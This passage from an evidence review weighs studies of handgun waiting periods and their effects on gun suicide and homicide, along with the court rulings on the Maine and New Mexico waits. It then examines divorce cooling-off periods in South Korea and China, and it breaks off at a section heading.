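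Some evidence supports the result. Before the laws took effect, gun suicide trends did not differ significantly between the two groups of states. Several modern methods gave similar answers, and the analysis found no effect when it was rerun as if the laws had started five years early. The study also leaves out most of the states that gained and lost a wait under the Brady Act, so it adds evidence from different laws. But many of the laws studied date from the 1960s and 1970s, and the records begin only six years before California's law, which leaves little time to check the earlier trend there.

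The estimates for particular groups cannot be right. Hadah and colleagues report that waits reduced gun suicides among people aged 55 and over by 25 per 100,000, which they describe as a 40 percent fall. In their data, the average rate for this age group was 24.99 across all counties and 18.6 in the counties that adopted a wait. A fall of 25 is therefore larger than the whole average rate in the adopting counties, and it would be a 40 percent fall only if the starting rate were about 62. The estimated fall for white people, 14.4, is also larger than their average rate in the adopting counties, 12.6.

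These figures are also inconsistent with the headline result. If white people made up 80 percent of the population, 14.4 fewer deaths per 100,000 among them would lower the overall rate by 11.5, but the study found a drop of 0.92. A likely cause is that some counties have very few people in a given group. One death in a county with 200 older residents is a rate of 500 per 100,000, and a handful of such counties can dominate an average. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that the subgroup estimates are imprecise, and the estimate for older people is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). They still present older adults as the group that benefits most, the reverse of what Donohue and colleagues found.

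Non-gun suicides also fell significantly among men, older people and white people after states adopted waits. This raises a more basic doubt, because a delay in buying a gun should have little effect on suicides that don't involve one. Hadah and colleagues suggest that a wait might interrupt a wider crisis, or that the adopting states may have been improving mental health care or passing other protective laws at the same time. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that those changes also caused some of the fall in gun suicides.

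Researchers have also used women as a check, reasoning that women seldom use guns and so a waiting period should not affect their gun suicide rate. The rate did not fall. But in California, women who owned handguns were 35 times as likely to die by gun suicide as women who did not, while for men the ratio was about eight. If waiting periods protect new buyers, they should protect women too, so the fact that women's rate did not fall is weak evidence against that theory.

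Evidence from repeals is also mixed. In eight states that repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5 percent compared with six states that kept them, which is close to what other researchers have found. But non-gun suicides rose by 12.6 percent, and gun suicides among older people fell, so easier access to guns was not the main reason suicides rose in those states. Hadah and colleagues also cite Oliphant (2022), who found that suicide rates rose after Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour waiting period, though one state's experience is weak evidence.

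The overall estimate also depends on the method. An earlier version of *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah and Compta, 2025) used another modern estimator on nearly the same counties and found a fall of about 0.5 per 100,000, or 7 percent, which was not statistically significant. The figure of 3,000 lives comes from applying 0.92 per 100,000 to the whole country, including the many states with no wait, so it does not measure the lives existing laws save. If a national wait cut gun suicides by 3 to 5 percent from the 2018 total of 24,432, it would prevent roughly 700 to 1,200 deaths a year compared with having no waits anywhere.

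MD Psych Foundation's *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) describes another 2026 study, which found that waiting periods were associated with 13 percent fewer gun suicides. The study also linked licences for carrying a concealed gun to a 9 percent reduction. Such a licence does not delay a purchase, so the results may reflect other differences between states with strict and lax gun laws.

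| Study | Years | Change in gun suicides | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and Cook | 1985–1997 | About −6% at 55 and over; unclear otherwise | Many states misclassified; check and wait combined |
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | −7% to −11% | Disappears when states have their own trends |
| Edwards and colleagues | 1990–2013 | About −3% | Effect persists after repeal |
| Donohue and colleagues | 1987–2019 | −3.3% | Counts permits as waits |
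| Arnold and Priestley | Around the Brady Act | About −5% | Border counties may differ in other ways |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | −12% | Impossible subgroup figures; non-gun suicides fell too |

### How reviewers rate the evidence

The research organisation RAND has reviewed the evidence on American gun laws since 2016. Its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found "moderate" evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides. This is the second-highest rating on RAND's scale. It required at least two supporting studies and none that contradicted the conclusion, according to The Trace (2020). RAND's final scheduled review, published in January 2026, drew on 207 studies of all kinds of gun laws, up from 67 in the first edition (RAND, 2026).

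The 2020 rating for waiting periods reflects confidence that an effect exists but gives little information about its size. It may also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because several of the studies rely on the same few years of the Brady Act. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), by Schell and colleagues, found that the estimated changes in gun deaths after individual laws were often small and uncertain.

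### Do people use other means, or another gun?

Most researchers find no clear evidence that people switch to other methods of suicide. Neither Edwards and colleagues nor Donohue and colleagues detected a rise in non-gun suicides. Arnold and Priestley's estimates, a 5 percent fall in gun suicides and a 2 percent fall in all suicides, are also consistent with no such rise. Guns account for about half of American suicides, so if nobody switched methods, a 5 percent fall in gun suicides should reduce the total by about 2.5 percent, which is close to what they found.

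The statistics alone cannot show whether waiting periods reduce suicide overall, because a small rise in suicides by other methods would cancel the benefit. In the data that Luca and colleagues used, the average state had about 10 gun suicides and 7 other suicides a year per 100,000 adults. If a waiting period cut gun suicides by 3 percent, a rise of just over 4 percent in other suicides would offset the reduction. Their main estimate of the change in non-gun suicides is close to zero, but its margin of error includes a rise of about 6 percent. In some of their models, the rise was statistically significant.

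Medical evidence makes it unlikely that deaths by other methods would fully replace the gun suicides that waiting periods prevent. Suicide attempts with a gun are fatal far more often than attempts in general, and Edwards and colleagues note that most people who survive an attempt later die of something other than suicide. Even if every delayed buyer attempted suicide by other means, some would survive. Waiting periods could save fewer lives than those averages suggest, because people who set out to buy a gun may be more determined to die than most people who attempt suicide.

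A bigger limit on waiting periods is that they delay new purchases but don't remove guns people already own. Donohue and colleagues found that delays had less effect where more households had guns, which gives some support to the NRA-ILA's objection that a delay cannot affect existing owners. The study's estimates imply that a delay cuts gun suicides among young adults by roughly 11 percent where a fifth of households own a gun and by 6 percent where half do. Edwards and colleagues found a similar pattern using background checks as a rough measure of gun buying, with the clearest effects in states that ran the fewest checks per person. RAND reports that household gun ownership is associated with 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between states.

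Hadah and colleagues suggest that a wait could still help an owner who tries to buy another gun during a crisis. But it would help only if the owner wanted the new gun in particular, and it is hard to believe that many people with a working handgun at home would.

### Would a longer wait save more lives?

If most suicidal crises pass within hours, a wait of two or three days should provide most of the benefit of a longer one. Edwards and colleagues found no additional benefit from waits of a week or more. They were cautious about this finding because only a few states had changed the length of their waits, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

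Hadah and colleagues reported a dose-response relationship in which each extra day of waiting was associated with a 0.74 percent fall in gun suicides, which implies a fall of about 7 percent for a ten-day wait. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, and it came from the older regression method, which can be biased when laws take effect at different times in different places. The subgroup estimates are again implausible. For people aged 55 and over, the estimated reduction was 5.63 deaths per 100,000 for each day of waiting, which would bring the average rate below zero on the fifth day.

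The California deaths suggest that a longer wait could help some people, but not many. A 30-day wait instead of the ten-day one could have directly prevented at most the 172 deaths between day 11 and day 30, or about 14 a year in a cohort that covered roughly three-fifths of the state's adults. Some of those buyers would have waited the 30 days and still killed themselves.

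## Do handgun waiting periods reduce homicide, and what do they cost buyers?

Waiting periods may prevent some homicides, but the evidence is weaker than it is for suicide. Estimates of the fall in gun homicides range from about 5 percent, which could be chance, to 17 percent, which is probably too high. For most buyers, the wait is an inconvenience. It may make a few less safe, and nobody seems to have counted how many.

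A wait gives an angry buyer time to calm down, and it may also deter some people from buying a gun at all, so that they don't have one when an argument breaks out months later. Edwards and colleagues doubted that calming down would matter much for homicide, citing research in which about 80 percent of offenders reported getting their guns from illegal or second-hand sources, where no dealer makes them wait.

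### The 17 percent estimate

Luca and colleagues' homicide results depended less on their method than their suicide results did. They found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides from 1970 to 2014 by about 17 percent, or 36 a year in an average state. Other homicides did not change significantly, so killers do not seem to have switched to other weapons. They also found a 17 percent reduction in gun homicides for 1990 to 1998, a period in which the federal Brady Act imposed waiting periods on states that had not chosen them. They estimated that the waiting periods in force in 2014 prevented about 750 gun homicides a year, and that extending them to every state would prevent another 910.

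When Luca and colleagues allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend, the estimated reduction in gun homicides shrank to 12 percent but remained statistically significant. Adjusting for permit systems barely changed the estimate, so the screening that comes with permits does not explain the result.

Other details make the findings less certain. For the Brady years, the estimated reduction was 10 percent and not statistically significant until Luca and colleagues adjusted for background checks. That adjustment relies on about a dozen states that gained background checks with no new waiting period or with one that soon ended. The estimates also shrank when small states counted as much as large ones, so a few large states account for much of the effect. Homicide rose and fell sharply over these decades, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not control for changes in policing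 or drug use.

Homicide may also have been falling already in states that were about to adopt a wait. Gun homicides were about 7 percent lower in the year before adoption than several years earlier. That difference could be chance, but in many tests on their own data, Edwards and colleagues also found that states were more likely to adopt a delay after years of lower homicide. If whatever had lowered homicide kept working after the law passed, researchers would mistake its effect for the law's.

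The figure is also hard to reconcile with where criminals get their guns. If only a fifth of gun killings involve a gun from a dealer, waits would have to prevent 85 percent of those killings to cut the total by 17 percent, even though many of those killers will have owned the gun for years. This calculation is rough, because killers may use dealers more than other offenders do, and fewer dealer sales should eventually leave fewer guns to steal or resell. But the supply of stolen and resold guns would shrink slowly, and the estimated fall in killings reached its full size within a year of adoption.

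### Why Edwards and colleagues found no clear effect

Edwards and colleagues found no statistically significant change in homicide, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in 2018. However, their best estimate was that gun homicides fell by about 5 percent. The ranges below are calculated from the standard errors that the two teams reported.

| Analysis | Years | Change in gun homicides | 95 percent range |
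|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, main result | 1977–2014 | −17% | −28% to −5% |
| Luca and colleagues, with state trends | 1977–2014 | −12% | −20% to −3% |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady years | 1990–1998 | −17% | −27% to −5% |
| Edwards and colleagues | 1990–2013 | −5% | −11% to +2% |

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Any true reduction from 3 to 11 percent would fit both Edwards and colleagues' estimate and Luca and colleagues' estimate that allows for state trends.

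Part of the remaining gap arises because Edwards and colleagues allowed for trends in every estimate. Luca and colleagues did not allow for them in the Brady years because they had too few years of data from before the Act. The longer period also includes law changes from the 1970s and 1980s that Edwards and colleagues did not study.

The teams also disagreed about which states had waits. Edwards and colleagues recorded a five-day wait in Arizona, Georgia, Nevada, Ohio and South Carolina from 1994 until the federal wait ended. Luca and colleagues found that Nevada, Ohio and South Carolina used instant checks throughout, and that Arizona and Georgia switched to them early. Counting these states as delayed would shrink the estimate of any real effect, because most of their buyers did not have to wait. Edwards and colleagues list 21 states with new delays under the Act. If five of them had no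 real wait, a true effect of 17 percent would look like roughly 13 percent. The distortion would be larger in practice, because Ohio and Georgia are populous, but it probably would not bring 17 percent down to 5.

Other choices made less difference. Edwards and colleagues adjusted for more factors, such as mental health spending, accidental poisonings and the share of Democrats in the legislature, but without those adjustments their estimate was still only 6.5 percent. Both teams gave more weight to more populous states, so weighting cannot explain the gap.

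Both teams used the older regression method, which Donohue and colleagues found had roughly doubled the apparent effect of delays on suicide. If the bias is similar for homicide, the 17 percent figure would shrink by about half. The null result is also uncertain. When Edwards and colleagues repeated their analysis with police data instead of death certificates, they estimated a 12 percent fall in gun homicides, with a margin of error ranging from a large fall to a moderate rise.

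### The gun-buying surge of 2012–13

Koenig and Schindler (2023), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, instead studied six months when the delay laws barely changed but demand for guns jumped. Barack Obama won re-election in November 2012, and in December a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Many Americans expected stricter gun laws or wanted protection, and gun sales reached record levels. Executives at gun companies reported a rush of first-time buyers. Congress passed no new restrictions, and demand soon receded.

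Koenig and Schindler compared states that delayed handgun purchases with states that let buyers take a gun home at once. The states with delays included California and Florida, which had fixed waits, and New York, where a permit could take six months. They found that handgun sales rose less in these states, and that homicide rates over the same months were about 2 percent lower than expected from the comparison with the other states.

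An early draft, Koenig and Schindler's *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides* (2018), put the homicide effect slightly higher, at 3 percent, and the relative fall in handgun sales at 14 percent, based on monthly background checks. It also reported that Google searches about buying guns rose no less in the delay states, which suggests that weaker demand for guns there did not explain the fall in sales. Searches for gun shows did not suggest that buyers had moved to less regulated sellers, and federal law made it hard for most of them to buy a handgun in another state.

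This tests impulse more directly than a comparison before and after a new law. The delays were already in place, so the timing of legislation cannot explain the result, and the surge brought in many people who had not been planning to buy a gun. The draft also describes how patient and impatient buyers should behave. The difference comes from present bias, a tendency to discount everything that happens later than today.

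In simplified form, let C be the cost of a gun, including the trouble of buying it, and v the value of the first day of owning it. Let β be the weight a person gives to the future compared with today. Someone who can take the gun home at once will buy it today rather than tomorrow if

v > (1 − β) × C.

If there is a wait, the first day of ownership also lies in the future and counts for less, so the condition becomes

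β × v > (1 − β) × C.

Suppose C is $500 and β is 0.9, so the right-hand side is $50. A frightened buyer who values the first day with a gun at $52 will buy one that is available immediately. With a waiting period, that day counts for only $46.80, which is less than $50, so the buyer puts off the purchase until tomorrow. The same reasoning applies each day after that, so the buyer never purchases the gun.

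A two-day wait would deter an impatient buyer almost as much as a ten-day one. Patient buyers would hardly notice two days, and the effect on them should grow gradually with the length of the wait. Koenig and Schindler reported that sales looked more like those expected from impatient buyers, with a clear drop even where the delay was short.

The need for a second trip to the shop could produce the same pattern, because buyers have to make one whether the wait is two days or ten. The model assumes that the burden of completing a purchase is nearly the same in states with and without delays. That seems doubtful for buyers who live far from a gun shop, as Nancy Coshow did.

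Under either explanation, this result looks more like a burden effect than cooling off. In states with a fixed wait, the background check comes at the start, so fewer checks mean that fewer people began a purchase, not that more people changed their minds while waiting.

### Who was killed

The circumstances of the killings fit the idea that impulsive people bought fewer guns. Koenig and Schindler found that the difference in homicide came mainly from impulsive assaults, with some signs of less domestic violence. In the draft, guns accounted for the whole difference. The additional victims in states without delays were more often middle-aged, an age at which gun homicide is less common. Most of the additional women died at home after an argument, while the men mostly died elsewhere, though arguments were a common cause for them too.

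The evidence on domestic violence is the least certain. Edwards and colleagues analyzed killings by spouses and partners separately and found no effect of delay laws. Each state has few such killings in a year, so the study could have missed a small effect. Numbers this small can also easily produce a misleading pattern by chance.

The 2 percent figure leaves out any lives that waiting periods save in ordinary months, because Koenig and Schindler compared the surge with ordinary months in the same states. Still, 2 percent is a lot for six months of sales. Those sales added little to the number of guns Americans already owned, so for the figure to be right, the additional buyers must have been unusually likely to kill someone soon after buying. That is possible if they were impulsive people who had no gun before, but an effect this large is a good reason to want the result repeated in another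 surge.

### What a wait costs buyers

If Koenig and Schindler are right, waiting periods reduce homicide by reducing gun sales, and most of the people who give up on buying a gun would never have hurt anyone. Some of them lose little because they did not want the gun enough to come back, but others lose the means of protection they were looking for. Sales figures do not show how many people are in each group.

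The Maine dealers who challenged the law reported significant losses, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. One specialised in weekend gun shows, which end before a buyer can complete the 72-hour wait.

The most serious objection to waiting periods is that they delay buyers who are in danger. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Murphy, Rowen and Wynosky, 2026), the request for the Supreme Court to hear the Maine case, describes a gun shop customer, a young woman with a stalker. Local police had advised her to buy a gun because they were an hour's drive from her home. A couple had come to the same shop after a home invasion. Andrea Beckwith, who brought the case, survived domestic violence and trains other victims to use guns. The waiting period usually causes the whole delay for such buyers, because more than 90 percent of federal background checks finish within seconds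 or minutes.

Maine's waiting period exempts police officers, security guards and sales between family members, among others, but it has no exemption for a buyer under threat. Murphy and colleagues pointed out that the wait applies even to people with a permit to carry a concealed gun.

The Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence supported the law. Its representative told legislators that advocates advise victims against getting a gun, because an abuser is more likely to use it against them than they are to use it in self-defence. The Coalition also said it could help keep victims safe during the three-day wait. This help may be less useful to someone threatened by a stranger or living far from services.

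Some evidence suggests that buying a handgun does not make people safer on average. Cummings and Koepsell, in *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, compared 117 homicide victims with similar people who had not died. A handgun purchase was associated with about twice the risk of being killed, and the increase lasted for more than five years. But people who fear an attack are more likely both to buy a gun and to become victims, so the gun may not have caused the extra risk. The study also cannot show what happens to people who need a gun immediately but have to wait days for it.

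The homicide studies provide an indirect check because they count everyone killed, including any buyer killed during the wait, so their estimates are already net of those deaths. Edwards and colleagues' range includes a rise in gun homicides of at most about 2 percent, so waits probably do not cause many more deaths in this way than they prevent. But those figures leave out rapes, beatings and the fear of spending three days unarmed, and an average cannot settle whether a law should impose that risk on a particular person.

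An exception like Minnesota's, for buyers whose lives are under threat, could reduce the burden on buyers. But an angry buyer can also claim to be in danger, so someone has to check the claim quickly, and a rural police force may not manage that in three days. Exempting people who can show they already own a working handgun would be easier to justify, since a delay is unlikely to stop them from shooting anyone.

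The amount of inconvenience worth accepting depends on the number of local gun deaths. Maine had 178 in 2021, and 158 of them were suicides. Even if the other 20 were all homicides, a 17 percent reduction in homicides would have prevented about three deaths, and a 3 percent reduction fewer than one. In a state like Maine, the case for a waiting period therefore depends almost entirely on preventing suicide. Suicides have since risen to 92 percent of the state's gun deaths, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Upholds 72-Hour Waiting Period Law* (2026).

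### What the courts did with the evidence

Evidence that waiting periods save lives has had little influence on whether American courts uphold them. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court set a two-step test for gun laws. Judges first ask whether the text of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, covers what a person wants to do. If it does, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation, so a law can fail regardless of how many deaths it prevents.

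Maine's attorney general submitted expert evidence that waiting periods reduce suicide and homicide, and the challengers to the state's waiting-period law did not contest it. A federal trial judge initially blocked the law anyway, in February 2025, because Maine had not shown that it resembled earlier gun laws.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled against New Mexico's seven-day wait in August 2025. The majority held that the Second Amendment covers purchases because people cannot keep or carry guns without first acquiring them. It also found that waiting periods were neither longstanding nor widespread. Murphy and colleagues traced the earliest waiting period to California's one-day wait of 1923 and argued that states first used waits to give police time to check buyers.

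In December 2025, the full Tenth Circuit refused New Mexico's request to reconsider *Ortega v. Grisham* (2025). Judge Richard Federico wrote in dissent that legislators had been trying to address the state's gun deaths, which numbered 550 in 2022, a rate 84 percent above the national average, and had relied on several studies of waiting periods. He thought this made the case important enough to rehear, but he accepted that the law's purposes might not decide whether it was constitutional. New Mexico did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and a federal court has since halted the law.

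In April 2026, the First Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about Maine's 72-hour wait. The judges reasoned that the law regulates what happens before anyone keeps or carries a gun. They therefore presumed it lawful unless the challengers could show that it was abusive, and did not reach the historical question. Evidence played a small part in this step, when the judges called the wait a reasonable response to "a documented problem".

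They did not examine how strong the documentation was. Maine's legislators had cited an American Academy of Pediatrics report that credited waiting periods with a 17 percent fall in gun homicides and estimated that they could save over 900 lives a year. The legislators had also cited a second study with the same 17 percent figure. Both sources' figures match those of Luca and colleagues, so the legislators had probably heard one study's results twice. The court's account of the legislative record does not mention Edwards and colleagues' finding of no significant effect.

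In August 2026, the challengers asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement. The Court declined, Andrews (2026) reported on October 19 in *Supreme Court won't hear challenge to Maine's 72-hour waiting period*. In declining, the Court did not endorse either ruling, so the two appeals courts still disagree. Colorado's law is in an awkward position because its three-day wait is as short as Maine's, but the state is in the Tenth Circuit.

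Longer waits may be harder to defend, even under the First Circuit's approach. The judges noted that Maine's three-day wait was no longer than the period federal law allows for a background check. California's ten-day wait and Hawaii's fourteen-day wait exceed that period, and researchers have found little evidence that the extra days save many lives.

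## Do divorce cooling-off periods save marriages or only delay their end?

Cooling-off periods prevent some divorces and only delay others. In South Korea, waits of a few weeks seem to have prevented roughly one divorce in twenty, while couples kept filing at about the same rate as before. Divorces fell much further after China introduced a 30-day wait in 2021, but some of those divorces were only postponed, and other things changed besides the wait.

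### Filings and completed divorces in South Korea

Before the courts introduced waiting periods, South Korean couples who agreed to divorce could complete the process within a few hours, or by the next day at the latest. The divorce rate had risen from 1.5 per 1,000 people in 1995 to 3.5 in 2003. In March 2005 the Seoul Family Court began making couples wait a week. It raised the wait to three weeks a year later, and most other courts soon adopted waiting periods too. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee 2013) used the different starting dates to estimate the effect and found that divorces fell but filings did not.

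In the 2010 draft, Lee matched monthly filings at 54 courts and branches from 2003 to 2008 with records of completed divorces, and compared the results with three explanations.

| | Filings just before the wait | Filings afterwards | Completed divorces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is a burden | Rise | Fall | Fall |
| Couples learn something unexpected | No change | No change | Fall |
| A passing emotion fades (projection bias) | No change | No change | Fall |
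| What Lee found | Up about 4% | No clear change | Down about 5% |

The small rush to file suggests that some couples saw the wait as a burden, though the rise was significant only at the 10 percent level. Since a divorce took a day at most, completed divorces should have risen just as much in those two months, but they did not. Lee attributed this to imperfect matching, because couples could choose among as many as six courts, while the study assigned each divorce to a court by the husband's address.

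After the waits began, completed divorces fell by 4.7 percent in the version of the analysis that adjusts for each month's national level. Filings barely changed, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 2.5 percent to a rise of about 3 percent. Couples who decided not to file because they foresaw the burden of waiting could therefore explain perhaps half of the fall in divorces, but probably not all of it. The difference between divorces and filings is less clear in a second version, which lets each court follow its own trend. In that version, divorces fell by 5.5 percent and filings by 2 percent, and the margin of error for filings includes a fall of 5 percent.

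Filings stayed stable at the courts with waits, which also suggests that few couples went to another court to avoid the wait.

Wie and Kim (2015), in *Between Calm and Passion*, reached a similar conclusion and estimated a larger effect, of about 9 percent. They found that more couples cancelled their filings once a wait applied. The wait did not affect couples who had already separated or who had conclusive grounds for divorce. That counts against the burden explanation, because separated couples also have to wait and come back. It is weaker evidence for Wie and Kim's interpretation that emotion made the difference. People who have lived apart have had time to calm down, but they also know what living apart is like, so they have less to learn during the wait.

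Lee's comparison of seasons does little to distinguish emotion from information as explanations for the fall in divorces. The fall was largest in August, at about 9 percent, and there was no significant effect from November to March. Lee linked this pattern to the discomfort of the Korean summer, but the seasonal differences are too uncertain to give that explanation much support. By a rough calculation from the reported margins of error, even the August and February effects do not differ reliably.

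### Did the couples divorce later?

A wait that only postpones divorces lowers the monthly count once. Suppose 100 couples a month file under a new three-week wait. About 70 of the divorces due in the first month move into the second, but a similar number move from the second month into the third, so the count returns to 100. If five couples a month decide permanently against divorce, the count settles at 95. If those five come back and divorce a year later, it returns to 100 after the first year.

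Lee found that divorces were 11 percent lower in the month a wait began, 4 percent lower over the next six months and 3 percent lower after that, so some of the effect outlasted the wait by many months. The effect may have shrunk from 4 to 3 percent because some couples were going back to divorce after waiting, or by chance. Wie and Kim found that their 9 percent reduction lasted over the long run, which is better evidence that most of these couples did not simply divorce a little later.

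The fall in divorces in the first month is suspiciously small. A three-week wait should have removed most of that month's divorces, and even a one-week wait should have removed almost a quarter. Many of the divorces in the data must have avoided the new wait, or Lee matched them to the wrong court. Some couples shortened the wait by accepting counselling. Others had contested divorces, in which one spouse had to prove the other's fault; these made up 22 percent of divorces in 2002. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, which may partly explain why Lee's estimate is about half of Wie and Kim's.

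Longer waits appear to reduce divorces much more than shorter ones. Waits under three weeks had no detectable effect, three-week waits reduced divorces by about 4 percent, and longer waits reduced them by about 21 percent. Most of the evidence on longer waits comes from the national rule of June 2008, which required three months for couples with minor children and one month for others. Lee credited the rule with a fall in divorces of about 20 percent.

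That figure probably reflects mostly postponement, because the data end only six months after the rule began. If half of divorcing couples had minor children, lengthening their wait from three weeks to three months would push about ten weeks of their divorces out of a 26-week period, a fall of 38 percent. For the other couples, the rule would push out a little over a week of divorces, a fall of 5 percent. Overall, divorces in the period would fall by about 22 percent even if no couple changed their minds.

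The same problem affects Lee's check on the eight courts that had no wait until the national law imposed one. Because those courts did not choose the rule, rising divorce rates could not have prompted them to adopt it. But their couples went from no wait to a wait of one or three months, and divorces fell by about 21 percent, less than postponement alone would predict. Filings also fell by about 3 percent where waits exceeded three weeks, which may mean that a longer wait deters some couples from applying at all.

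Even when a divorce never happens, the marriage may not have been saved. The couple may have reconciled, or they may have separated without finishing the paperwork, and both outcomes look the same in divorce counts.

### How China's 30-day rule works

Since January 2021, Chinese couples who agree to divorce have had to go through five steps, which Eastmoney's *上半年婚姻数据出炉 “离结比”继续走高* (2026) lists as application, acceptance, cooling-off, review and registration. The couple apply at a civil affairs office, and a 30-day wait begins once officials accept the application. Either spouse can void the application by withdrawing during the wait, according to *Couples seeking divorce given some breathing space* (2021). If neither does, the couple have another 30 days to return and collect the divorce certificate. Sixth Tone's *‘Cool-Off Period’ Greatly Lowered Divorce Rate, China Says* (2021) reports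 that the whole process takes 30 to 60 days and that officials cancel the application if the couple miss the second appointment.

Both spouses always had to agree to a divorce, but the rule now requires them to keep agreeing for at least a month. If each spouse independently has a 10 percent chance of wavering, the chance that at least one wavers is 19 percent. Couples who do nothing also stay married, whether they have reconciled, forgotten the date or failed to get time off work.

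People who went through the month-long cooling-off period disagreed about its value. Li, a woman from Chengdu, said the month had helped her reach a final decision, and she went ahead with the divorce. Lian, a 26-year-old in Shenzhen, told Sixth Tone that the wait was "completely unnecessary" and might only prolong people's pain.

### The rush and the empty month

China registered 296,000 divorces in the first quarter of 2021, 72 percent fewer than in the previous quarter. This comparison greatly exaggerates the effect of the cooling-off period, although state officials presented the drop as a success.

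Couples had hurried to divorce before the rule began. The New York Times (2021) described a woman named Shi who paid a fixer $50 on 30 December to watch a government website for open appointments. She got one that evening and was divorced the next morning. The newspaper reported more than a million filings in the last quarter of 2020, up 13 percent on a year earlier. If filings would otherwise have stayed level, the rush brought forward about 120,000 divorces.

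First-quarter divorces were still 71 percent below the total of about 1.02 million for the same months of 2019, a comparison that avoids the inflated baseline. Most of that fall was due to timing. Nobody who applied under the new rule could finish before the end of January, and couples who used all of the second period finished a month later. The quarter could therefore include only a month and a half to two months of divorces, or 510,000 to 680,000 at the 2019 rate. Subtracting the 120,000 that the rush had moved earlier leaves 390,000 to 560,000. The actual count was lower, so some couples had probably given up or were taking longer, but far fewer than 71 percent of them.

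Figures for the next quarter support this. Yicai Global's *Divorce Rate Halves After China Brings In Cooling-Off Period* reported 966,000 divorces in the first half of 2021, so 670,000 couples divorced between April and June, more than twice as many as in the first three months.

### Why the annual totals stayed low

However, divorces did not return to their old level. The totals below cover divorces registered by agreement. The totals up to 2023 are derived from figures in *The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* (Zheng, Niu and Chen, 2024). The 2024 total comes from *China records 6.1 million marriage registrations in 2024* (Cheng, 2025), and the 2025 total comes from CGTN's *2025* (2026).

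| Year | Registered divorces (millions) | Compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.70 | −8% |
| 2018 | 3.81 | −6% |
| 2019 | 4.05 | |
| 2020 | 3.74 | −8% |
| 2021 (wait begins) | 2.14 | −47% |
| 2022 | 2.10 | −48% |
| 2023 | 2.59 | −36% |
| 2024 | 2.62 | −35% |
| 2025 | 2.74 | −32% |

Registered divorces in China are still rising slowly, from 1.331 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.383 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026). The 2026 total reached 2.08 million by the end of September, according to Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026).

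The rush cannot explain years of lower totals, but the pandemic probably explains some of the dip. Divorces fell by 8 percent in 2020, before any wait applied, and the pandemic is the likelier cause. Zheng and colleagues suggested the newly passed law might already have been having an effect, but a law that would make divorce slower from the following January gave couples a reason to hurry. Divorces jumped by 23 percent in 2023, after China lifted its pandemic controls, though some of those couples may have abandoned an earlier application during the wait and reapplied. Either way, the totals since 2023 are a better guide to the lasting change than those of 2021 and 2022.

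Fewer couples are also marrying in China. Marriage registrations fell from a peak of 13.5 million in 2013 to 6.8 million in 2022. This decline was too gradual to halve divorces in a year, and divorces kept rising during its first years. It matters more for recent divorce totals, because fewer new marriages lead to fewer divorces for years afterwards, with or without a waiting period.

Some couples went to court instead, where the 30-day rule does not apply, and the annual totals exclude their divorces. Eastmoney reports 891,000 court divorces for 2024, which is consistent with the total of about 3.5 million divorces of both kinds reported by Yicai Global (2025). China's overall divorce rate in 2019 was 3.36 per 1,000 people, which implies about 4.7 million divorces, some 650,000 of them in court. On these figures, court divorces rose by about 240,000 while registered divorces fell by 1.43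 million. A shift to the courts could therefore account for at most about a sixth of the fall. Divorces of both kinds combined were about a quarter lower in 2024 than in 2019, compared with about a third lower for registered divorces alone.

Some couples applied for divorce but never completed it. Zhang Yan, a family lawyer in Shenyang, told Sixth Tone that many couples changed their minds after thinking again about children and property, but that others might have missed the second appointment. Telling these groups apart would require counts of applications, withdrawals and missed appointments. The annual totals include only completed divorces, so they can't be used to repeat the test that worked in South Korea.

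### The estimate of 2.6 million

Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the wait prevented an average of 2.6 million registered divorces a year cannot be right. Couples registered an average of 2.28 million divorces a year from 2021 to 2023, so the estimate implies that without the wait the average would have been 4.88 million, a fifth more than in the record year of 2019. Even if divorces had kept growing as they did from 2017 to 2019, the average would have been about 4.6 million, making the whole shortfall about 2.3 million.

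The error comes from estimating seven numbers from only seven data points, one for each year from 2017 to 2023. The national model estimates a starting level and the effects of the wait, economic output, inflation, population, urbanisation and income. A model with as many unknowns as observations fits any data perfectly, so there is no way to calculate a margin of error. Zheng and colleagues nonetheless described the result as statistically significant. They also coded 2020 as half covered by the rule, although nobody had to wait that year.

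The study acknowledged that seven years of national data were too few and used provincial data for support. Its analysis of 31 provinces together found an average fall of 43,530 divorces per province, which it presented as reinforcing the national estimate of 2.6 million. But that average implies a total fall of 1.35 million, about half the national estimate. When the same equation was run separately for each province, the estimated falls added up to 2.63 million, but these regressions have the same flaw as the national one. For Henan, the estimated fall is 278,000 divorces a year, or 89 percent of the province's highest annual total in the period.

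The figure of 1.35 million is compatible with the totals, but it doesn't isolate the wait's effect. Every province adopted the rule on the same day, which left none for comparison, so the estimate could include the effect of anything else that lowered divorces nationwide after 2020. The same problem affects Dong (2023), cited by Zheng and colleagues as finding that quarterly divorces in 2021 were 33 to 42 percent below those of the previous three years. China's wait probably had a larger effect than South Korea's early ones, given how abruptly divorces fell and how long they stayed low, but these figures can't establish its size.

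### Who pays for the delay

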